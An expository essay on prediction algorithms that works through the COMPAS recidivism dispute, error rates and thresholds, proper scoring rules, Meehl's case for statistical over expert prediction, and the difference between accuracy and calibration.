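# Predictive accuracy as a design goal for algorithms, and its conflicts with calibration and fairness

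## Risk scores, errors and the dispute over COMPAS

A prediction algorithm estimates something unknown about a person or a case, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, whether a patient has a disease, or whether police will arrest a defendant again. Banks, hospitals and courts act on these estimates, and the people who build and buy the systems mostly compare them by accuracy, roughly how close the estimates come to what happens. A judge may also want a stated risk of 70 percent to come true 70 percent of the time (calibration), and a defendant may want the system's mistakes to fall no more heavily on one racial group than on another. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. This conflict became widely known in 2016, when journalists accused COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate the risk of re-offending, of bias against Black defendants. Its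 defenders used the same records to argue that a given score meant much the same risk for Black and white defendants.

A risk-scoring system uses features, which are recorded facts about a person, such as age and number of earlier arrests. Its developers choose a target, the recorded outcome they train it to predict. In criminal justice, the target is often a new arrest within two years. This is an imperfect proxy for a new crime, since some crimes lead to no arrest and some arrests involve no crime. A person who has the target outcome is called a positive, even if the outcome is bad, and everyone else is called a negative. The system produces a risk score, a number from 0 to 1 that is treated as the probability that the person is a positive.

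Risk scores seldom reach 0 or 1 because the features don't fully determine the outcome. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) formalize this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Among people who share the same features, some fraction is positive, meaning they have the outcome being predicted, and no procedure that uses only those features can tell which people those are. If 70 of every 100 such people are positive, the right score for all 100 is 0.7. The share of positives in a group is its base rate. To turn scores into yes-or-no decisions, someone picks a threshold, and the system flags everyone who scores above it. A flag might mean detention, closer supervision or a second look.

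### Errors in a worked population

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and everyone scores either 0.7 or 0.2. The scores are correct in both groups because, in each, 70 percent of the people who score 0.7 are positive, as are 20 percent of those who score 0.2. The groups differ only in how many people have each score. In A, 600 people score 0.7 and 400 score 0.2. In B, 200 score 0.7 and 800 score 0.2. Everyone who scores 0.7 is flagged.

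| | A: positive | A: negative | B: positive | B: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 0.7) | 420 | 180 | 140 | 60 |
| Not flagged (score 0.2) | 80 | 320 | 160 | 640 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 300 | 700 |

The base rate is therefore 50 percent in A and 30 percent in B. A flagged person who turns out negative is a false positive, or false alarm. An unflagged person who turns out positive is a false negative, or miss. Each error rate is the number of mistakes of one kind divided by the number of people who could have suffered that mistake. The definitions below match those in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, a philosophy paper that surveys eleven proposed tests of fairness.

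| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (flagged negatives ÷ all negatives) | 180/500 = 36% | 60/700 = 8.6% |
| False negative rate (unflagged positives ÷ all positives) | 80/500 = 16% | 160/300 = 53.3% |
| Positive predictive value (flagged positives ÷ all flagged) | 420/600 = 70% | 140/200 = 70% |
| Hit rate (correct predictions ÷ everyone) | 740/1,000 = 74% | 780/1,000 = 78% |

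The system classifies 76 percent of cases correctly across both groups. Its accuracy is higher in B, even though it misses more than half of B's positives, because B has many negatives and most of them go unflagged. A flagged case is equally likely to be positive in either group, but a negative in A is about four times as likely to be flagged as a negative in B.

The denominators are easy to mix up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to be positive. That share is actually the complement of the positive predictive value. Here it is 30 percent in both groups, so someone who used it would find no gap between A and B.

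### Setting the threshold from the costs of error

Nothing in the scores themselves fixes where the threshold should go. That depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. For a person whose probability of being positive is p:

- a flag is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F;
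- no flag is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × M.

Flagging is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M. Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), and so the rule is to flag when

p > F / (F + M).

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the harm of a false alarm and the harm of a miss. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the people at 0.7 are flagged. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8, and nobody in either group is flagged. Flagging a person at 0.7 then has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, compared with 0.7 for not flagging them. The false positive rate drops to zero in both groups, all 800 positives become misses, and the hit rate falls from 76 to 60 percent. If a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops below 0.2 and all 2,000 people are flagged.

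The derivation assumes that the scores are calibrated probabilities. It also assumes that someone can assign numbers to the harm of a needless night in jail and the harm of a crime that detention would have prevented, but it does not specify who should do so.

### The COMPAS dispute of 2016

The for-profit company Northpointe developed COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes it as in use by many states and localities for bail, sentencing and parole. The defendant answers a questionnaire, and the software produces separate scores for the risk of re-offending, of violence and of failing to appear in court. Each score runs from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Race is not an input. Northpointe, since renamed equivant, explains in its *Official Response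 to Science Advances* that the great majority of the 137 items critics have sometimes counted as inputs concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score.

*Machine Bias*, a May 2016 investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues for the American newsroom ProPublica, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black people. It opened with two petty thefts in Florida. An 18-year-old Black woman with a juvenile record scored 8 and had no new charges two years later. A 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery scored 3 and went on to break into a warehouse. The first case illustrates a false positive and the second a false negative, though two cases can't establish a pattern.

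The pattern came from records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched names and birth dates to court records, a method that went wrong in just under 4 percent of a sample they checked. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missed hearings. For the error analysis they treated medium and high scores alike as a flag. Their counts for Black and white defendants give these rates:

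| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Hit rate | 64% | 67% |

Among people with no new arrest, then, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Angwin and colleagues also called the tool "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip", since 61 percent of the people it flagged had a new arrest. That comparison understates the tool's accuracy, because the 61 percent is a positive predictive value. In these data 45 percent of all defendants had a new arrest, so flags assigned by coin toss would have been right about 45 percent of the time. The tool was still weak, however. Given two defendants, it ranked their risks in the right order about 64 percent of the time, below the 70 percent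 that Northpointe's own validation study treated as satisfactory.

Northpointe replied that its predictions were about equally accurate for both races, and the predictive values of 63 and 59 percent roughly support this. It also objected that counting medium scores as flags inflated the false positive rate. Including medium scores does raise the rate, but the disparity remained when ProPublica counted only high scores, with false positive rates of 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants.

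ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* added another measure, the likelihood ratio, which divides the share of positives who are flagged by the share of negatives who are flagged. It was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. The response wrongly inferred that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to re-offend than a Black defendant with one. By ProPublica's own counts, 59 percent of flagged white defendants re-offended, compared with 63 percent of flagged Black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag raises a group's starting odds of re-offending, which were lower for white defendants. In the worked population, the ratios are 2.3 in A and 5.4 in B, although 70 percent of flagged people in each group are positive.

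The fullest rebuttal came in September 2016 from Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They took 5,278 of the same defendants and asked whether a given score went with the same rate of re-arrest in each race. It nearly did:

| COMPAS category | White re-arrest rate | Black re-arrest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
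| High | 73% | 75% |

Adding race to a statistical model that already included the COMPAS score did not significantly improve its predictions. COMPAS also ranked people about equally well within each race. A randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one about 69 percent of the time among white defendants and 70 percent among Black defendants.

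The error gap remains in Flores and colleagues' own table, which shows false positive rates of 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants, and false negative rates of 28 and 50 percent. When they flagged only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 14 and 5 percent and the false negative rates rose to 62 and 80 percent. They remarked that people with little tolerance for further crime would prefer the lower cutoff and others the higher, which is the trade-off between F and M in the threshold rule. They fairly object that Northpointe designed the recidivism scale for people on probation, not for defendants awaiting trial, but the objection applies to Broward County at least as much as to the journalists, because the county was using the scores in decisions about pretrial release.

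According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), an error in applying the two-year cutoff left too many recidivists in the data. Correcting it lowers the overall recidivism rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent and changes the predictive values, but the false positive and false negative rates hardly change. The false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so the extra recidivists don't affect it. The false negative rate is calculated only from recidivists, and the extra ones had scores typical of that group. ProPublica's central accusation survives the correction because it rests on these two error rates.

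Both sides could be right because they counted the same people but divided by different totals. In the 2016 data, 805 Black defendants and 349 white defendants were flagged and had no new arrest. Among all defendants with no new arrest, they made up 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants, the figures behind the charge of bias. Among all flagged defendants, they made up 37 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants, a slightly better result for Black defendants. Groups A and B show the same effect without the noise. More of A's members score 0.7, including more of its negatives, so a larger share of its negatives is flagged even though every score is correct. Kleinberg and colleagues described the dispute as one between critics who pointed to unequal errors and defenders who pointed to scores that mean the same in each race, and proved that an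 imperfect tool cannot in general satisfy both demands when base rates differ. ProPublica itself covered this research in *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*.

Both sides also treated arrest records as an accurate measure of who re-offended. Flores and colleagues wrote that the gap in re-arrest rates reflects the behavior of both defendants and the justice system, and their data cannot separate the two. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a risk score can have equal predictive value for arrest across racial groups but unequal predictive value for crime.

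Judges in many courts now consult such scores but make the decision themselves. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026), all 58 of the state's trial courts use them, with 191,381 reports in the year to June 2025, excluding Los Angeles, and no county lists COMPAS. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, recommend that New Mexico keep its tool only as decision support. Louisiana is the only state that uses a score to bar prisoners from parole automatically, ProPublica reports. Michigan planned to begin testing a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels on December 1, 2026. Officials expect it to predict violence about 30 percent more accurately, but Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, notes that the state did not explain in its announcement how it arrived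 at that figure.

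## What predictive accuracy is and why systems are built for it

The 30 percent gain in accuracy that Michigan officials expect has no definite meaning until they name a measure. Developers use several, and the same two systems can swap places when the measure changes. Four are common:

- The hit rate, the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct, depends on where someone sets the threshold.
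- The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with half credit for a tie. A perfect ordering earns 1 and a random one 0.5. The figure of about 70 percent that Flores and colleagues gave for COMPAS is an AUC.
- The Brier score is the average squared gap between the score and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. Lower is better.
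- The logarithmic score starts from the probability that the system gave to whatever happened, and takes minus the natural logarithm of it. A probability of 0.7 earns 0.36 and one of 0.01 earns 4.6. Lower is again better.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) groups such measures by whether they use the decisions that follow from a threshold, the order of the scores, or the size of the probabilities. In the worked population, across both groups, the 800 people who score 0.7 include 560 positives, and the 1,200 who score 0.2 include 240. The table below grades those scores and three alternatives for the same people to show how much the type of measure matters.

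| Scores for the 800 and the 1,200 | Hit rate (threshold 0.5) | AUC | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.2 | 76% | 0.75 | 0.180 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 76% | 0.75 | 0.235 | 1.11 |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 60% | 0.75 | 0.222 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 for everyone | 60% | 0.50 | 0.240 | 0.67 |

The AUC is the same in the first three rows because the order of the people never changes. The hit rate is the same in the first two, although a score of 0.99 badly overstates a risk of 70 percent. Scores of 0.99 and 0.01 give a slightly better Brier score than giving everyone 0.4, the overall base rate, but a much worse logarithmic score, because each confident mistake adds a penalty of 4.6.

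Which group the original scores work better for also depends on the measure. Group B has the higher hit rate and the better Brier score (0.17 against 0.19), but group A has the higher AUC (0.74 against 0.69). B's many low-scoring negatives improve its averages, but more than half of its positives also score 0.2, so the scores separate B's positives from its negatives poorly.

A buyer can learn very little from the hit rate when the outcome is rare. Suppose 100 people in 10,000 have a disease. A program that always answers no has a hit rate of 99 percent but finds nobody who is ill. A test that finds 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 300 healthy people has a lower hit rate, 96.8 percent. If M and F again stand for the harm from a miss and a false alarm, always answering no does 100M of harm and the test does 20M + 300F, so the test is better whenever a miss is more than 3.75 times as bad as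 a false alarm. The Brier score can also mislead. Giving all 10,000 people a probability of 0.01 produces a score of 0.0099, which looks far better than the 0.18 in the table, but it doesn't distinguish any person from any other. It is more useful to compare a score with the one that the base rate alone would produce on the same cases.

### Proper scoring rules

A forecaster who wants a good grade may have a reason to report something other than what she believes. Under a proper scoring rule she has none, since reporting her true probability gives the best expected grade. The Brier score is proper, and the proof takes one line. Suppose a share q of similar cases is positive and the forecaster reports p for each of them. Positives cost her (1 − p)² and negatives cost her p², so her average penalty is

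q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the term (p − q)² depends on her report, p, and it is zero exactly when p equals q. For people whose q is 0.7, an honest report has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a report of 0.9 and 0.30 for a report of 1. The remaining term, q(1 − q), comes from uncertainty that the features don't resolve, and no choice of p removes it.

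The logarithmic score is also proper, but the unsquared gap between the reported probability and the outcome isn't. If 70 percent of cases are positive, a report of 0.7 has an average gap of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a report of 1 has an average gap of only 0.30, so the forecaster does better by claiming certainty. Prati and Johari state the general condition for a penalty that depends only on the size of the gap, t, to be proper. The penalty's slope divided by t must be the same at t as at 1 − t. This ratio is always 2 for squared error, but for the unsquared gap it is 1/t, which is 3.3 at a gap of 0.3 and 1.4 at a gap of 0.7.

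The hit rate gives a forecaster no reason to misreport a probability, but little reason to report it precisely. With a threshold of 0.5, reports of 0.51 and 0.99 receive the same score. Prati and Johari note that the AUC need not be proper at all. A developer who wants usable probabilities therefore has reason to train and evaluate a system with the Brier or logarithmic score, even if the final decision is yes or no.

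### Accuracy as the aim of belief

Some philosophers hold that accuracy is the basic aim of belief, and that the rules of rational belief apply because following them serves that aim. They work with credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1. James Joyce began this line of argument in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), and Richard Pettigrew developed it at length in *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016).

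Someone with a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't violates the laws of probability, because the two add up to more than 1. An older argument against having such credences is that they leave her open to exploitation. She would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for one that returns a dollar if it doesn't, and so lose 20 cents for certain. Joyce wanted an argument that doesn't depend on money. If it rains, her total squared error is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, and the total is the same if it stays dry. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would be more accurate in either case, with a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

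Plotting her two credences as a point on a square, with rain on one axis and no rain on the other, shows why this works in general. Credences that obey the laws of probability lie on the diagonal where the two numbers add up to 1, and the ends of the diagonal are the two possible truths. Her point, (0.6, 0.6), is off the diagonal. Moving it to the nearest point on the diagonal, (0.5, 0.5), brings it closer to both ends, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance to each falls by 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Joyce proved that under a broad class of inaccuracy measures, including squared error, for any set of credences that breaks the laws of probability there is another that obeys them and is more accurate in every possible case. Pettigrew takes accuracy to be the only fundamental source of value in belief, and derives further rules from it, such as matching one's credence to a known chance.

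The argument rules out incoherent credences but gives no reason to prefer one coherent pair to another. Credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain have a total squared error of 0.02 if it rains and 1.62 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total of 0.5 either way, so neither pair is better in both cases. Choosing between them requires evidence about the weather.

Hilary Greaves raised a harder problem in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). In one of her cases, Emily sees a child in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 50 percent chance of coming out. If she is certain that the child isn't there, all ten will come out. If she believes what she sees, her credence about each of the ten is 0.5, for a total squared error of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she denies what she sees, her squared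 error is 1 for the first child and 0 for the others. So if rational belief meant the greatest total accuracy, Emily should disbelieve in a child she can plainly see. Real forecasts also sometimes change the outcomes they predict. A bank that charges risky borrowers more, for example, may cause some of the defaults it predicts.

### The practical argument for accurate systems

People who build risk scores usually argue from the use of predictions:

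1. The right action depends on an outcome that nobody knows yet.
2. Better estimates of that outcome allow better choices.
3. Statistical rules estimate it more accurately, on average, than experts do.
4. So institutions should use statistical rules and build them to be as accurate as possible.

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, made the classic case for the third premise in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives examples of the questions that interested Meehl: which applicants a law school should admit, whether a parole board should release a prisoner, and whether a hospital should admit a depressed patient to prevent a suicide. Each choice depends heavily on what the person will do next. The premise fits other decisions less well. For example, a sentence meant as punishment depends on what the defendant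 has already done.

The second premise holds for anyone who uses the estimates sensibly, but the gain can be zero. Suppose a court knows only that 40 percent of the population in the worked example is positive, and that misses and false alarms are equally bad. Its best policy is to flag nobody, which produces 800 mistakes. With the scores of 0.7 and 0.2, it can flag the 800 people at 0.7, which reduces the mistakes to 480. But if false alarms are enough worse than misses to put the threshold at 0.8, the court flags nobody with or without the scores. A better estimate helps only if it moves someone across the threshold, and even then the resulting action may not improve anyone's life.

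### Statistical rules against experts

The oldest study that Meehl found came from the Illinois parole system. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess picked 21 yes-or-no facts about each prisoner, such as whether he had ever held a job, and gave one point for each favorable answer. According to Recht, of the 68 men with at least 16 points, only one committed another crime. Of the 25 men with fewer than five points, 19 did. Burgess hoped that such a method would make parole more liberal and less political. In a 1928 report he compared it with the judgments of two prison psychiatrists, using a sample of 1,000 men:

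| | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points, with a cutoff of ten | 86% | 51% |

Burgess's sum of points was one percentage point more accurate than the better psychiatrist at predicting success, and it matched whichever psychiatrist was better at predicting violations. But each psychiatrist was clearly less accurate than the method on one of the two outcomes, and both could answer "uncertain", while the method gave a prediction for every man.

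In Meehl's comparison, an expert and an actuarial rule receive the same information and answer a question with a short list of possible answers. The actuarial rule combines the information by a fixed procedure based on how often things happened in the past. In clinical judgment, the expert combines it informally in his head. The expert may still be needed to collect the information, for example by observing a patient's expression and recording it. The range of usable information has grown since 1986, when Meehl remarked that computers could hardly recognize printed characters. Language models can now process a patient's whole electronic record.

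Meehl discussed about a dozen further studies in the book, and found that the rules were seldom worse than the experts and often much better. Later reviews agree. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, summarized 136 studies by calling the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. The breakdowns that Recht reports from two meta-analyses show how much of that result is "equal":

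| | Rule clearly better | About the same | Expert clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues (2000), 136 predictions | 46% | 48% | under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), 48 predictions | 52% | 38% | 10% |

In the Grove analysis, "about the same" means within roughly five percentage points. When the rules were better, they were more often far better. When a rule and an expert tie, the rule is still the better choice in practice if it costs less than the expert's time. But because ties occur, a buyer can't assume a particular rule will predict better than the staff it would replace.

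COMPAS may be an example of this. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online, showed each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants, and asked who would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62 percent of the time, against 65 percent for COMPAS. By the standard of the Grove analysis that is a tie, even though the participants were not experts.

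### The bail study

Bail decisions offer a much larger test. American judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail a defendant before trial, and each time they are supposed to predict what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to make the same prediction and simulated what would happen if courts followed it. Two of the researchers, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, also worked on the 2016 proof about COMPAS.

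The main difficulty is missing outcomes. If a judge jails someone, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime after release. An algorithm might recommend releasing a man whom the judge jailed, and nobody can tell from the records whether that would have been a mistake. He may resemble released defendants on paper but be more dangerous in a way that the judge noticed in court and the file doesn't mention.

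The researchers dealt with this partly by using the fact that cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Because the researchers know what every released defendant did, they can have the algorithm choose the ten riskiest of the 90 to jail, then compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the 80 the strict judge released. This method works only for jailing more people than the lenient judge did, so any estimate for defendants whom even lenient judges jail needs further assumptions.

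In one simulation, following the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime. Kleinberg and colleagues also considered whether judges were pursuing goals other than the one the algorithm predicted, such as preventing violent crime or avoiding racial inequity. They found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that courts could have these gains while reducing racial disparities. These results are stronger evidence than a higher hit rate would be, because they measure crime and jailing. But they are simulated, so no judge had to follow the algorithm and no defendant or police officer could react to it.

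### Forecasters against bots in 2026

Forecasting tournaments now pit people against AI systems on questions far outside Meehl's narrow setting, where the answer depends on news and on reasoning about events that have no table of past cases. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports these scores for the bot team, where zero would mean a draw and a negative number means that the professionals did better:

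| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to separate from luck (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places in a combined ranking, and six of the top ten, down from nine of ten the season before. The choice of bots matters greatly, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a separate benchmark, published a similar finding in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, made their forecasts in 2024, so they and the current models did not face the same questions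 at the same time.

By 2026, the best bots matched the best human teams on open questions, where Meehl had thought human expertise indispensable. Their results extend the third premise of the practical argument to a new kind of predictor, but they don't confirm his claim about simple rules, because these bots are not actuarial tables.

### Why grading by averages favors a rule

Recht thinks the long record of wins for statistical rules is unsurprising, because the way researchers score predictions nearly guarantees it. His derivation starts with N people, each with recorded features x and an outcome y of 1 or 0. A forecaster makes a prediction p for each person and receives a penalty S(p, y). The forecaster's result is the average penalty over all N people.

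Under Meehl's terms the forecaster has only the features, so two people with the same features must get the same prediction. Sort the people into groups with identical features. Let n be the number of people in one such group and q the share of them who are positive. That group adds

(n/N) × [q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)]

to the average. The prediction for one group appears in no other group's term, so the forecaster gets the best overall result by choosing the best p for each group separately. That choice depends on only two things, the penalty and the rate q. With the Brier score the best prediction is q itself, as the one-line proof above shows. With the hit rate it is "yes" when q is above one half and "no" when it is below. Nothing else about the people can improve the grade. Recht calls this "metrical determinism": once the parties agree to grade by averages, the measure has already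 settled what the best method is, and that method is a matter of counting.

Suppose an expert decides on instinct that 100 of the 800 people who score 0.7 in the worked population will turn out negative. If her instinct draws on nothing beyond the recorded features, about 70 of those 100 will be positive, so she makes about 70 mistakes where the rule would have made about 30. Inconsistency also makes her forecasts less accurate. If she wavers between 0.5 and 0.9 for people whose true rate is 0.7, her average is right, but each forecast is off by 0.2 and her Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.25.

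However, the derivation covers only the best possible rule, which someone could calculate only after seeing all the outcomes. A real rule has to estimate q from earlier people. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no facts allow 2,097,152 combinations, more than 2,000 for every man in a sample of 1,000, so most combinations would have no past cases to count. Adding up the points reduced them to 22 possible totals, but it also treated very different men as alike. Recht warns that a rule can have too few features, too many or useless ones, and that missing data is a common problem in predictions about people. An expert can therefore beat a badly built rule without contradicting the proof. The proof explains why a good rule is hard to beat, and the meta-analyses show that real rules are usually good enough to have this advantage.

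#### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to relying on statistical predictions. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero, while the table will still give 90 percent.

Meehl accepted that experts may notice such things, but he argued that someone should record when an expert overrides the table and trust the overrides only if the record is good. The book closes with the words "always the actuary will have the final word". The rule can also use the broken leg if it appears in the data.

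This answer works for exceptions that recur. A hospital can count how patients with broken legs behave and add the fact to its table. The answer works less well for exceptions that are rare and all different, because few cases accumulate. Suppose an expert overrides the rule for five people who score 0.7 and is right about three of them. She has beaten the rule on those five, but someone who picked five people at random would do at least as well about 16 percent of the time. Yet she may have had an excellent reason in each case, based on knowing how legs and cinemas work rather than on any count. The derivation still holds, since it assumed that the expert and the rule had the same information. But an expert with a fact that the file lacks can improve on the rule, which weakens the step from "the rule wins on average" to "use the rule alone".

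#### Ageing data

A rule also relies on the future resembling the past. Suppose the rate among people who score 0.7 drops to 40 percent because a city has opened a good job program. The rule still flags all of them and is now wrong about most of them. Its Brier score for this group is (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09 worse than that of a rule updated to predict 0.4.

Recht regards this as the most worrying weakness of statistical prediction. Technology companies call it staleness and retrain their systems constantly, but he writes that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they stop working within years. Experts don't automatically do better, because their experience also goes out of date, and neither experts nor rules can predict much if the future is nothing like the past. But a parole officer may hear about the job program long before its effects show up in two-year re-arrest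 records. The case for a rule therefore depends on someone paying to maintain it, and comparisons of accuracy leave out that cost.

#### The person's own case

Experts and statistical methods both draw on earlier cases, so the uniqueness of a case is no reason in itself to prefer the expert. This holds even if an average over thousands of strangers seems irrelevant to the person facing the decision. Bradford Hill, the epidemiologist who championed randomized trials in medicine, observed in 1952 that if every patient were truly unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients would be as useless as a statistician's table.

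A better version of the complaint concerns who suffers the errors. Suppose judges make 580 mistakes in the worked example and the rule makes 480. The rule might correct 200 of the judges' mistakes and make 100 new ones. The average improves, but 100 people whom a judge would have treated correctly now suffer an error, and the lower total doesn't explain why it should fall on them. Recht adds that doctors and trial judges often weigh benefits to the person in front of them that actuarial grades leave out. He therefore rejects Meehl's closing line as a general principle, but accepts the result for clear multiple-choice questions with good data. That seems to be the right reading of the evidence. An institution responsible for thousands of similar cases has a strong reason to care about the average, but a weaker reason to forbid its staff from ever departing from the rule.

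### Why institutions compare systems by accuracy

Developers also build for accuracy in large part because it is convenient. To measure it, a developer sets aside some past cases before training, called held-out data, then runs the finished system on them and compares its predictions with the recorded outcomes. The check takes little time, needs no new subjects and yields a single number, so an agency can rank ten competing products in an afternoon. Finding out whether a risk score reduces crime or saves lives takes a trial or a change of policy, and perhaps years of waiting. Large organizations also tend to have suitable records already. Recht notes that bureaucracies simplify people into data to make decisions about them. A system that predicts one recorded field from the others fits easily into that process.

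Held-out data help guard against a system that has merely memorized its training cases. They provide much weaker evidence of how the system will perform in a new setting, because they usually come from the same years and place as the training data. A system can be accurate on records from 2020 and inaccurate for people in 2026. The records also have gaps left by earlier decisions. In a bail court's files, outcomes are known only for defendants whom a judge released, so high accuracy on those files is no evidence of accuracy for the people kept in jail.

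## Calibration and how it differs from accuracy

A court can use held-out records to find which of ten products has the best Brier score, but not to learn what a score of 0.7 from that product means. If the product is calibrated, 70 of every 100 people with that score turn out positive. In general, a system is calibrated when, for every score s, a share s of the people who receive it are positive. This idea is modeled on weather forecasting. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid calls a forecaster well calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days for which he gave a 30 percent chance, and likewise for every other probability he gives. Dawid reports that experienced forecasters mostly achieve this.

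The condition has to hold at every score, not just on average. Suppose a faulty system gives 0.1 to the 800 people in the worked population whose true rate is 70 percent, and 0.6 to the 1,200 whose true rate is 20 percent. Its average score is 0.4, the same as the base rate, even though it ranks the two groups in the wrong order. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) use the term "global balance" for this weaker property, in which only the averages have to match.

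A system can be calibrated but useless for telling people apart. If 40 percent of people are positive, a system that gives everyone a score of 0.4 is calibrated over the whole population, and its Brier score is 0.24. A system can also sort people well but be miscalibrated. If scores of 0.7 and 0.2 are raised to 0.9 and 0.4, the hit rate stays at 76 percent and the AUC at 0.75, but only 70 percent of the people who score 0.9 are positive. The Brier score worsens from 0.18 to 0.22, which is still better than the 0.24 from giving everyone the same score.

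*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, suggests picturing the difference by plotting how many positives and how many negatives receive each score. Accuracy depends on how far apart the two distributions lie along the score axis, while calibration depends on their relative heights at each score. In the worked population, 560 positives and 240 negatives score 0.7, a ratio of 7 to 3, and 240 positives and 960 negatives score 0.2, a ratio of 2 to 8. Both ratios are what calibration requires, even though the distributions overlap a good deal.

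### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score combines the two properties, and a short derivation separates them. Take everyone with a particular score s, and let q be the share of them who are positive. Their average squared error is (s − q)² + q(1 − q), by the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper. If w is the share of the population with that score, then adding up over all the scores gives

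Brier = Σ w(s − q)² + Σ w q(1 − q).

The first sum is the miscalibration. The second is the error that would remain if every score were replaced by the true rate behind it. To compare it with the error from using the base rate b alone, note that the average of q over the whole population is b. So

Σ w q(1 − q) = b(1 − b) − Σ w(q − b)².

The term b(1 − b) is the uncertainty, which depends only on the base rate. The last sum is the resolution, and it grows as the system separates people into sets with different outcome rates. Putting the pieces together,

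Brier = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

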